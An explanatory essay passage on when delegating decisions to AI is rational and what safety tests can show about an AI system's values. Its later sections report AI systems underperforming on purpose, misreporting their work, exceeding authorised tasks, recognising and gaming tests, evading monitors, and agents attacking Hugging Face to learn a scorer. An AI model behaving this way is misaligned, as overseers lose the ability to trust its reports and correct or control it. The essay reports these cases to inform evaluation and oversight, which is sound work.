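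The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Bigman and Gray studied attitudes to machines making decisions, Myers and Everett studied trust in an adviser, Dillion and colleagues studied the quality of the advice, and Landes and colleagues studied whether the advice changes people's minds. A medic could refuse to let software choose between two casualties, trust it less than a colleague, find its explanation more thoughtful than the colleague's, and still change her ranking of the casualties after reading it. Myers and Everett also gave both advisers the same words, so the AI adviser could not gain trust by writing better advice, as a real one might.

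This is a problem for anyone who relies on distrust as a safeguard. Medics who would never delegate a moral decision to software may still let its values gradually influence their own decisions by accepting recommendations that seem plausible.

### Whether people can tell how closely a system matches them

McVay and colleagues measured how closely each system matched a medic, then showed her its decisions. People who use AI in ordinary life have no such measurement and often have to guess. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well they guess. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices involving real money. They then predicted, for a bonus, what an AI chatbot would choose on average when asked to decide for a human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a model several generations behind today's. The table shows four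 of the tasks.

| Task | People's own average | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 staked on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in a game where each player earns more by defecting | 57% | 51% | 10% |

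The predictions were far closer to what people themselves chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues call this error anthropomorphic projection. They measure it on a scale where 0 means that the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means that it equals the AI's. The nine tasks scored between 0.08 and 0.20. In the staking task, even this low score overstates the participants' accuracy, because they expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, when it was much more cautious.

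Participants also showed self-projection, expecting the AI to share their own leanings. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than another participant did tended to predict that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The AI had no information about either of them and had one average answer for everybody, so their own generosity should not have affected their predictions. They were not merely repeating earlier answers, because the generous participants also expected more generosity when they predicted how the AI would divide 200 tokens, a choice they had not faced themselves.

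Greater experience with AI did not noticeably reduce the error. In a later experiment with 300 other people, He and colleagues found that participants projected their own choices onto other humans about as much as onto AI, but their average predictions about humans were much more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself works reasonably well for predicting what a group of strangers will do, but it fails for an AI system, which is shaped by training rather than a human upbringing.

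Newer models might behave more as people expect, which would reduce anthropomorphic projection. He and colleagues think self-projection is more likely to last, because it arises whenever people with different preferences try to predict the same answer. If it carries over from money to medicine, a medic who favours her own unit will tend to assume that untuned triage software favours it too, while a colleague who ignores unit badges will tend to assume the software ignores them.

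### How better alignment can leave a user worse off

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how these errors could affect people who delegate. A user faces a decision whose details she does not know, such as how much to donate to a charity when the right amount depends on how effective the charity is. She can do what is usually best for her, spend effort finding out the details, or delegate to a biased AI system that knows them.

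Suppose the right donation for one donor is $100 on average but varies from charity to charity, with a standard deviation of $10. The numbers are invented. In the model, her loss is the square of her error, so she can compare three options:

- Giving her usual $100 costs her 10² = 100 on average.
- Researching the charity tells her the exact amount, so she loses only the cost of the effort, c.
- Delegating to an AI that always gives b dollars too much costs her b².

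She underestimates the bias because anthropomorphic projection makes her notice only a fraction, r, of it. She therefore expects to lose (rb)² by delegating, and she delegates if this expected loss is less than both 100 and c. Suppose she notices half the bias (r = 0.5) and is so busy that research would mean a loss of more than 100. Her AI provider then replaces its old model with one closer to her values.

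| | Old AI, $22 too much | New AI, $18 too much |
|---|---|---|
| Loss she expects from delegating | 11² = 121 | 9² = 81 |
| What she does | Gives her usual $100 | Delegates |
| Loss she suffers | 100 | 18² = 324 |

The new AI is better than the old one in every case, but the donor's loss more than triples because she now delegates to it. Although she misjudges the AI's bias, she could tell that the old AI was worse than her usual donation. The new one is just good enough that she wrongly expects it to do better. The upgrade wouldn't hurt a donor who saw the bias correctly, because she would use neither AI, and it would cut the loss of one who always delegated from 484 to 324.

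Delegating would beat her usual donation once the AI was within $10 of the right amount, and her misperception would be harmless if the AI had no bias. Partial improvement is dangerous because she could delegate while the AI was still worse than her usual donation, and the range of errors where this happens can be wide. If she noticed only a fifth of the bias, which is about the best score in the experiment, she would delegate to an AI that was off by almost $50.

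Self-projection has an equally odd result. Suppose the AI now gives what suits the average donor, and two donors with unusual tastes each assume that it shares 40 percent of their difference from the average. When busy, each can either delegate or give her usual amount, which loses 100. The first donor wants to give $15 more than average and expects to lose (0.6 × 15)² = 81 by delegating, so she delegates and actually loses 15² = 225. The second wants to give $17 more and expects to lose (0.6 × 17)² ≈ 104 by delegating, so she gives her usual amount and loses 100. The second donor does better even though her tastes are further from the AI's, because she expects a mismatch large enough to stop her from delegating.

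Excessive delegation is a prediction of the model, not an observed result, because nobody in the experiment delegated anything. The model also assumes that the donor never learns from experience, but a real donor might notice the extra $18 on her receipts. A medic choosing between two casualties would not get this kind of feedback. People who regard a machine's good advice as a fluke, or who refuse to let any AI adviser act for them, will delegate less than the model predicts, and some will turn down systems that would have served them well.

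A company that wants users to delegate has little reason to correct the donor's mistake, because the mistake leads her to delegate. The company could truthfully tell her that the new AI is better aligned than the old one, but this would not help her, because she would need to know that the new AI still gives $18 too much.

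## When handing over a decision is rational

People often do well by delegating to someone whose aims differ somewhat from theirs. An investor hires a financial adviser who charges fees she would rather not pay, and a patient leaves decisions to a doctor who spends less time on his case than he would like. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) start from such examples in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* and ask when an AI system is aligned enough for a person to delegate to it. In their view, the person should compare the result she expects from delegating with the one she expects from deciding herself.

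Whether it is rational to hand a decision to an AI system depends on how the system compares with the person in accuracy, value alignment and reach. Accuracy is how well the system's beliefs fit the facts, and reach is the range of options and problems open to it. A medic's triage software might estimate blood loss better than she does and be able to call a helicopter that she cannot, but give too much weight to protecting equipment.

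### An agent with the same values

Suppose the agent (whoever or whatever receives the decision) wants exactly what the person wants and differs only in its beliefs. An abstract example by Herrmann and colleagues fits the medic's case. The medic thinks a casualty is as likely as not to be bleeding internally, and she can either operate or wait. The right choice gains 1 and the wrong one loses 1, so she expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 from either.

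The software reads the man's vital signs, so its estimate depends on his condition.

| | He is bleeding | He is not bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Software's probability that he is bleeding | 80% | 10% |
| Value it expects from operating | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Value it expects from waiting | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Its choice | Operate | Wait |
| Actual result | 1 | 1 |

The software is never certain, but it makes the right choice in both situations. Delegating is therefore worth 1 to the medic, while deciding alone is worth 0.

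*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite case, an "anti-expert" who tends to be more confident in a claim when it is false than when it is true. If someone had wired the sensor backwards, the software might put the probability of bleeding at 20 percent when the man is bleeding and 80 percent when he is not. It would choose wrongly every time, and delegating would be worth −1.

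Dorst and colleagues treat deference as a willingness to give someone power of attorney over any decision. They prove that this is rational exactly when one totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Total trust means that for every quantity X and every number t,

one's own estimate of X, on learning that the agent's estimate is at least t, is also at least t.

The quantity could be litres of blood lost or the number of survivors. If the medic totally trusts the software and learns only that its estimate is at least three survivors, her own estimate will be at least three too.

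Trusting an agent on every yes-or-no question is not enough to make it rational to hand over a decision. In an example by Dorst and colleagues, someone assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent to three situations. Whenever she learns that an expert is at least 60 percent sure of something, she becomes at least 60 percent sure of it too, and the same holds for any other percentage. A bet pays 29 in the first situation but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert has one of three possible sets of beliefs and would take the bet with any of them. She expects the bet to lose 0.26 on average (0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13), so she would rather decline it herself.

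Total trust still does not require copying the agent's beliefs. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong about this work, gives the example of a slightly overconfident weather forecaster. When she says that rain is 75 percent likely, her listener becomes only 70 percent confident. He can still prefer to let her choose his bets on rain, because without her forecast he would have only his own vaguer estimate of 40 percent.

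### Delegating every decision

Delegating every decision is much harder to justify when the agent's values may differ too. Suppose the medic could look up exactly what the software believes and values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she can rationally delegate every decision to it only if, whatever she found, the software would share any strict preference she then had for one action over another. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

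The condition is so strict because a single disagreement makes delegation a mistake in at least one decision. Suppose the software might value one officer's life above the lives of two privates, and the medic would not. If she had to choose between saving the officer and saving the privates, she would expect to do better by deciding herself, so she cannot rationally delegate every choice to the software.

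The theorem lets any two actions be parts of a new one, so it assumes that such a choice could come up. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The software that estimates whether the man is bleeding is not certain of its own beliefs. When he is bleeding, it assigns a 20 percent chance that he is not, and in that case its own estimate would have been 10 percent. The medic can therefore delegate to it even though, if she saw its estimate, she would be more confident than it is.

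Nobody will ask triage software to make every imaginable decision, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to give one system general authority just because it has done well at a few tasks.

### Delegating one kind of decision

A narrow task may never raise the questions on which a person and an agent disagree. Delegating can be safe even if they disagree within the task. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who will soon have the chance to bet on rain. The bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains, but she does not yet know x. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. An agent with her values will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. She considers the agent so overcautious that she will be sure of rain if it says 60 percent and sure of no rain if it says 40 percent.

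At a price of 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by betting on her own judgment. The agent would bet only when it is going to rain, so delegating would gain her 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average. At a price of 0.3 the agent always bets, and at 0.9 it never does, just as she would on her own. Delegating therefore never leaves her worse off at any price, and sometimes helps.

She would still reject some of its choices. If the price is 0.9 and the agent estimates a 60 percent chance of rain, it will refuse a bet she would be sure of winning. She would do even better by hearing its estimate and then deciding for herself. *local trust* similarly suggests that a patient combine a doctor's estimate with what he knows of his own medical history.

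That is good advice for a patient with a week to think. A medic with forty casualties may have to choose between her own first impression and the software's ranking. Even with more time, she may combine the two badly, as people often did in the experiments on reliance.

### How much misalignment is too much

Misalignment can cancel the benefit of better information. In another example by Herrmann and colleagues, a closed box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8 points for Alice. She gains 2 points on average by opening it, so on her own she always does. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed whenever the remaining values were −5 and 3, and she would gain 2.33 points on average.

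But opening the box is worth either 4 points more to Bob than to Alice or 3 points less, and she does not know which. If it is worth more to him, he always opens it, and she gets the same 2 points as before. If it is worth less, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, and she gets 1.83. Both cases are equally likely, so she can expect 1.92 points from delegating. That is less than the 2 she can expect from opening the box herself, so she should not delegate.

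The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability, as a simple illustration with invented numbers shows. A person decides correctly 70 percent of the time and gains 1 when she does, so deciding herself is worth 0.70. A machine shares her values in 90 percent of cases and is then right 95 percent of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In the other 10 percent of cases it causes a loss, L. Delegation pays only if

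0.855 − 0.1L > 0.70,

which means that L must be below 1.55. If the worst the machine can do is waste about as much as a good decision gains, she should delegate. If it can cause a loss of 5, delegating is worth only 0.355, and she should decide herself.

| How often the machine shares her values | How often it is then right | Loss below which delegation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1.55 |
| 90% | 100% | 2 |
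| 99% | 95% | 24.05 |

The break-even point rises a great deal if the machine shares her values more often, but hardly changes if it becomes flawless in the cases where it already shares them. With a possible loss of 100, it would have to share her values in more than 99.75 percent of cases for handing over the decision to be rational. Tests can only partly reduce her uncertainty about how often it does. A person who believes the figure is 99 percent when it is really 90 will accept risks she should refuse, and He and colleagues found that people often misjudge how closely an AI system matches them.

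"90 percent" can also describe two different machines. If a machine departs from her values in one case out of ten, 1,000 decisions will lead to about 100 losses. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that it departs from her values in every case, she will probably suffer no losses, but she may suffer 1,000 unless she notices the first few and stops. The average number of losses is the same if she doesn't stop. Someone who could recover from 100 losses but not from 1,000 should be much more worried about the second machine.

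### Options the person does not have

Delegating can also be worthwhile because the agent can do things the person cannot. Herrmann and colleagues show this with two people who have the same beliefs and values but can open different boxes.

| Box | Average value if opened | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Alice and Bob |
| B | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| C | −1.67 | Alice and Bob |
| D | 2.5 | Bob only |
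| E | 5 | Bob only |

Alice and Bob each come across one of their available boxes at random and leave C closed. Alice can expect 0.67 points on her own (2 ÷ 3), while Bob can expect 1.9 (9.5 ÷ 5). She would gain by delegating to him even if he kept a point for himself each time. Reach can outweigh much worse misalignment than that. Alice should delegate even to an agent that was trying to harm her if the worst of its options were better for her than her own best one.

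Reach can also be a reason not to delegate. Software that can call a helicopter might save a man the medic could not, but it might also send the crew into enemy fire. Herrmann and colleagues mention AI systems that could manipulate people or enter high-stakes automated negotiations. Even if an agent handled every problem better than its user would, it could still leave her worse off by getting into much worse problems than she would have faced herself.

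Restricting what software can do is therefore one way to make delegation rational without improving the software's values. In the earlier illustration, removing the options that could cause a loss of 5 would limit the worst possible loss to 1 and raise the value of delegating from 0.355 to 0.755. The restriction would have a downside if some of those options were also the ones that saved lives.

### Incoherent preferences and unknown probabilities

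Herrmann and colleagues assume that people and AI systems have coherent beliefs and preferences and choose whatever has the highest expected value. They accept that this rarely holds in practice. An AI system might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its preferences with the context. But they argue that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and easy to understand, opaque systems will make the problem harder.

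This reply supports their warning about general delegation better than their case for limited delegation. Park found that business pressure could reverse some models' recommendations. If a system is that sensitive to context, a figure such as 90 percent may hold only for the kinds of prompts the testers used. Still, the comparison can work for an incoherent system, because the person only needs to predict how often it will choose well, not explain its choices by a consistent set of values.

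A system's errors are harder to predict when it does well on one task and badly on a similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers a user who decides task by task whether to delegate. If she knew the system's error on each task, she would delegate whenever it was below the level she could tolerate. In high-stakes work, organisations also want strong evidence that delegating is safe. Suppose a hospital tolerates an error rate of 5 percent and software seems to misread 3 percent of a certain kind of scan, but the true rate could be as high as 8 percent. A cautious hospital would keep reading those scans itself. It would then learn little about how the software does on them, so its caution could last long after the software had become good enough.

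Learning by trial and error works better when mistakes do little harm. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chose between deciding and delegating. The simulated person usually settled on the better policy if the results did not vary too much. The researchers note that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise.

Sometimes a person has no sensible way to assign probabilities. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to limit the worst possible result in such cases. Suppose a company's headquarters asks a local manager to choose how much to invest in a new market. The right amount for the company could be anything from nothing to $1 million. The manager knows the right amount but always wants to spend a fixed sum more. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and what the manager spends, both measured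 in millions of dollars.

If headquarters has to set fixed limits in advance, its best policy is to let the manager choose freely if he wants to overspend by no more than $500,000, and otherwise to fix the investment at $500,000 itself. When he wants to overspend by exactly $500,000, the worst possible loss is 0.25 whether he chooses freely or headquarters fixes the amount.

Headquarters can do better by choosing the limits at random. With a probability of one third, it could fix the investment at $250,000, and otherwise let the manager choose an amount between $500,000 and $1 million. The expected loss would then be at most 0.1875, whatever the right amount was. The best rule lowers this maximum to about 0.166. It always allows a low default amount, rules out amounts just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range with randomly chosen limits. Because of the gap, the manager can't spend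 just a little extra. He has to stay at the default or jump to a much larger amount, which he will want to do only when the market is good enough. The rule is still best if headquarters knows only the most he might want to overspend.

An army could hardly tell a casualty's family that it had decided at random how much freedom the triage software had that day. It would be easier to have the software follow the standard triage protocol by default and depart from it only in clearly exceptional cases, in ways that make sense.

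### When someone else bears the loss

The framework of Herrmann and colleagues measures results by the values of the person who delegates. That is enough for an investor risking her own savings, but not when others bear the losses. Suppose a recruiter uses the machine from the earlier illustration, and each departure from her values causes a loss of 4.5 to an applicant and 0.5 to her. She expects 0.855 − 0.05 = 0.805 from delegating and 0.70 from deciding herself, so she delegates. If the applicants' losses are also counted, delegation is worth only 0.355.

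A conscientious medic would count the casualties' losses as well as her own, but she would still weigh them by her own values. If she cares less about allied soldiers, delegating to the software may look rational to her because its mistakes fall mostly on them.

Delegating can also change how people treat others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which people bargained more fairly in games when they acted through a programmed agent. It also cites research in which people who delegated were more selfish and cheated more, as in the die-roll experiments. A person's own decisions therefore don't reliably predict what she will ask a machine to do for her.

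One response is to let someone who is responsible for all the losses decide whether to delegate. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) observes that companies often let divisions make their own manufacturing and purchasing decisions, but keep central control of advertising and union negotiations, which affect the whole company. By the same reasoning, the army should decide whether triage software may send out helicopters, since a medic may not see the losses her unit's flights cause in other units. However, the army may still give little weight to losses among civilians.

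### Keeping the right to overrule

Economists studied delegation between people long before anyone considered delegating to AI systems. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best for them. Suppose the boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and his favourite project gives her a share α of what her own favourite would give. If her favourite is worth 1, she can expect, before the cost of her own effort:

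- E + (1 − E)eα if she keeps formal authority
- eα + (1 − e)E if she delegates it

With the invented values E = 0.5, e = 0.6 and α = 0.8, she gets 0.74 by keeping authority and 0.68 by delegating. If E and e stay the same, delegating can never be better for her, because she would rather choose for herself when both of them know the facts. But if he works harder because she can no longer overrule him, raising e to 0.9, delegating gives her 0.77.

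This reason for delegating carries over poorly to software. A triage program presumably reads vital signs just as carefully when a medic can overrule it. Without that benefit, it is better in the model for the medic to keep the right to overrule the program.

That right may give her little control. In the model of Aghion and Tirole, a boss who knows too little rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal, because anything she picked would probably be worse. Urgency and overload make this more likely, and the medic faces both. Park applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it presents them, even if they still approve every decision.

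Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval but the boss can stop a project later at some cost, so she steps in only when the project is much worse than the alternative. The medic could likewise let the software send out stretcher teams and recall one if she saw a serious mistake. This would work well for a team that had only just set off, but not for an amputation, which can't be undone.

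Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a boss does better by delegating to a better-informed subordinate than by asking for his advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. She also usually does worse by keeping a veto than by delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. There is also evidence from companies that shared aims matter. Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2013), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, report that trust, which researchers use as a sign of how well people's preferences agree, helps explain how much firms delegate.

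In the rain example, where the agent reports its true estimate, hearing that estimate and then deciding was better than delegating. Dessein's result differs because a subordinate with his own aims may slant his advice to get the decision he wants. A manager who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate demand if headquarters has the final say, but has no need to if he can set the budget himself.

When a medic has time, she loses nothing by reading triage software's estimates and deciding herself, as long as the software reports the same estimates whoever has the final say. If it skews them to steer her towards its own ranking, her right to overrule it protects her much less.

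## What tests can show about a system's values

A medic who reads her triage software's estimates before deciding depends on it to report them honestly. If she delegates, she depends on it to choose well without her. She can't check either during an emergency, so someone has to test the software in advance. The argument from tests to trust runs as follows:

1. The system behaved well in tests.
2. The tests resemble the decisions it will face in use.
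3. The system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
4. Therefore it will probably behave well in use.

Engineers make much the same argument about bridges, and they can assume the third premise because an inspector's presence doesn't change how a bridge carries a lorry.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the army tests the software on 3,000 triage cases, and the testers count none of its choices as failures. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it failed in one case out of 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 independent cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests when none of them fails.

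"95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the tested system has a 95 percent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely a fault was before the test.

| Failure rate the testers want to rule out | Clean tests they need | Failures at that rate in a million decisions |
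|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 1 |

The number of tests needed depends on how much harm a failure could do. In the earlier illustration of delegation, a machine that could cause a loss of 100 had to share its user's values in more than 99.75 percent of cases. About 1,200 tests without a failure could establish that. If the possible loss were 10,000, it would take about 120,000 such tests.

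The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one a hundred times, the software might handle all hundred versions of a scenario the same way. In the worst case, they would have only 30 independent results and could rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent.

### Why rare decisions escape the method

The limit of 0.1 percent applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the army tests the software only on its own wounded soldiers, but one real casualty in a hundred is a prisoner, and the software always ranks prisoners last. The software would pass all 3,000 tests but fail in 1 percent of real cases, ten times the limit.

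Testers could avoid this by drawing their cases at random from real records, since 3,000 of them would include about 30 prisoners. But a random sample of that size would often miss a situation that arises once in 10,000 cases, with a 74 percent chance of containing no examples (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). The gravest decisions, such as whether to abandon patients who would slow down a retreat, may be this rare. Experts may also disagree about what would count as a failure in such cases.

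Even a familiar question may come up in an unfamiliar way. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, criticised single-prompt tests. A model may respond well at first but give way after the user gradually reframes the request. Software that refuses a medic's request to put her comrade first might agree after she has argued with it for ten minutes.

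Attackers also look for the cases a system handles worst. In prompt injection, for example, they hide malicious instructions in material the system reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes tests by the company Gray Swan, in which the most vulnerable model had a 94.3 percent chance of being compromised across 15 attacks, compared with 2.3 percent for the most resistant. An attacker who could insert text into patients' records would use whichever attack worked, so a low failure rate on ordinary records would offer little protection.

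Testers can write rare and hostile cases themselves instead of waiting for them to occur. This is often the only practical way to see how a system handles such cases, but the system can recognise an invented case as a test more easily than a real one.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of its models is better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent replies from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A newer model may therefore recognise a test that its predecessor didn't. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning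 to 'game' safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two models not to take covert actions, such as hiding what they had done, and measured the results in 26 kinds of test.

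| Model | Covert actions before and after training | Stated awareness of a test before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

The researchers think greater awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement. The additional runs in which o3 mentioned a test can account for at most 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell, and only if every one of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so awareness may have contributed more.

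Recognising a test can make a model behave worse in it rather than better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations during real use. According to Infobae, the test measured whether a model heeds warnings, and the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

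The reason may be that the models misjudged the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to see whether such beliefs affect behaviour. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its score rose substantially when they told it the right purpose and fell substantially when they told it the wrong one.

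The tests only approximately matched real situations, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study shows why testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. It is easy to recognise a fairness test when two casualties differ only in their unit badges, or two job applicants only in their names. Software that passes such a test may still treat people less equally in a crowded field hospital where nothing looks like a test.

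### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the triage software wrote "this looks like a fairness test, so I should ignore the badges", its testers would know to discount the result. Stated reasoning is less useful if it leaves out what determined the choice. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

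OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, gives some reason for that worry. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security restrictions and staying within its authority. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol did. But Astra has more control over its stated reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when they told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

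These findings make the number of flags harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, and a monitor caught 80 of Sol's offences but only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Other tests also favoured Astra, so its behaviour has probably improved, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

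Astra's evasions in those tests were mostly a response to instructions, and a model that can hide its reasoning on request may never do so without being asked. OpenAI has since reported a case without such instructions, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. When researchers gave Astra work on AI safety, it sometimes abandoned solutions that worked or reported obstacles that did not exist. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

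### Whether a model's values survive a change of wording

The OpenAI researchers tested whether the stated purpose of a task affected Astra's work by giving it matched programming tasks under two descriptions. Astra met about 16 percent of the hidden marking criteria when they described the tasks as research on improving AI capabilities, but only about 10 percent when they described them as safety research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that Astra had a strategy. He thinks it may have found the safety tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly.

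In Park's experiments, business pressure also changed some of the recommendations made by two commercial models, but never those about physical safety or honesty. A model's values can therefore be stable on some questions but not others, and a single overall score would not show this.

A system with stable values can still change its answer when the facts change. A medic who wants to save the most lives will rank two wounded men differently after she learns that a helicopter is ten minutes away. A changed answer reveals unstable values only when the new wording gives the system no reason to choose differently. For example, calling a bleeding man "the patient" instead of "the casualty" gives it no such reason. If the ranking changes anyway, the testers have not found a value that the medic could share or reject.

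The army could put each case to the software in ten wordings and record how often its choice changed. This would cost little and would show whether the software's profile holds only for the original questionnaire's wording. But the test would measure only consistency, so software that always ranked allied soldiers last would also pass.

### Good and bad results from the same year

Developers publish some reassuring results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and says the company had judged Claude Fable 5, an earlier and no less capable model, to pose very low alignment risk. Gray Swan independently tested Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. The model did well, with a rate of 4.1 percent across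 25 scenarios, according to UA.News. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 percent. Differences this large help people choose between models, although 25 scenarios cover few of the situations an assistant meets at work.

A good test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September after its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at finishing complex work. An agent that gets past obstacles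 is more useful, but it may also bypass limits that someone set on purpose.

The decision is evidence that the tests are useful, because they found a fault before the model was released to the public. It also means that a medic who trusts her software has to ask again after each update whether she should trust it.

A more serious failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a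 passing score regardless. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

About 95 percent of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But people give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work too. An agent told to find a helicopter for every casualty might exaggerate someone's injuries if there are too few helicopters.

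The incident also undermines two assumptions behind the failure-rate calculation. The first is that failures are independent. Of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack spread, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, so testing agents one at a time could have missed behaviour that arose when they interacted. The second is that testers have an accurate record of what happened. Wijk and colleagues found entries that agents had falsified in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These were small trials and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. If agents can alter the record, a record of good behaviour in tests needs checking too.

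Studying real use avoids some of these problems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents severely exaggerated their success in about 2 percent of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring also occurred in about 2 percent. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. Programmers can usually repair that kind of damage, but in triage, researchers studying real use would discover the failures only after people had died from them.

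### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings rather than its actions or writing. It could reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its stated reasoning shows no sign of it. Anthropic uses interpretability tools on transcripts from its behavioural tests. A second model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores of 6 or more for 32 percent of transcripts from Claude Opus 5, 36 percent from Opus 5.5 and 43 percent from the later Claude Mythos 5.2.

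Anthropic deserves credit for measuring its model's awareness of being tested, even though this makes its own results less convincing. But Cheema objects that, for Mythos 5.2, the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. A figure of 43 percent could come from a model that behaves better in tests than elsewhere, or from one that behaves worse, like Hsu and Arnesen's models.

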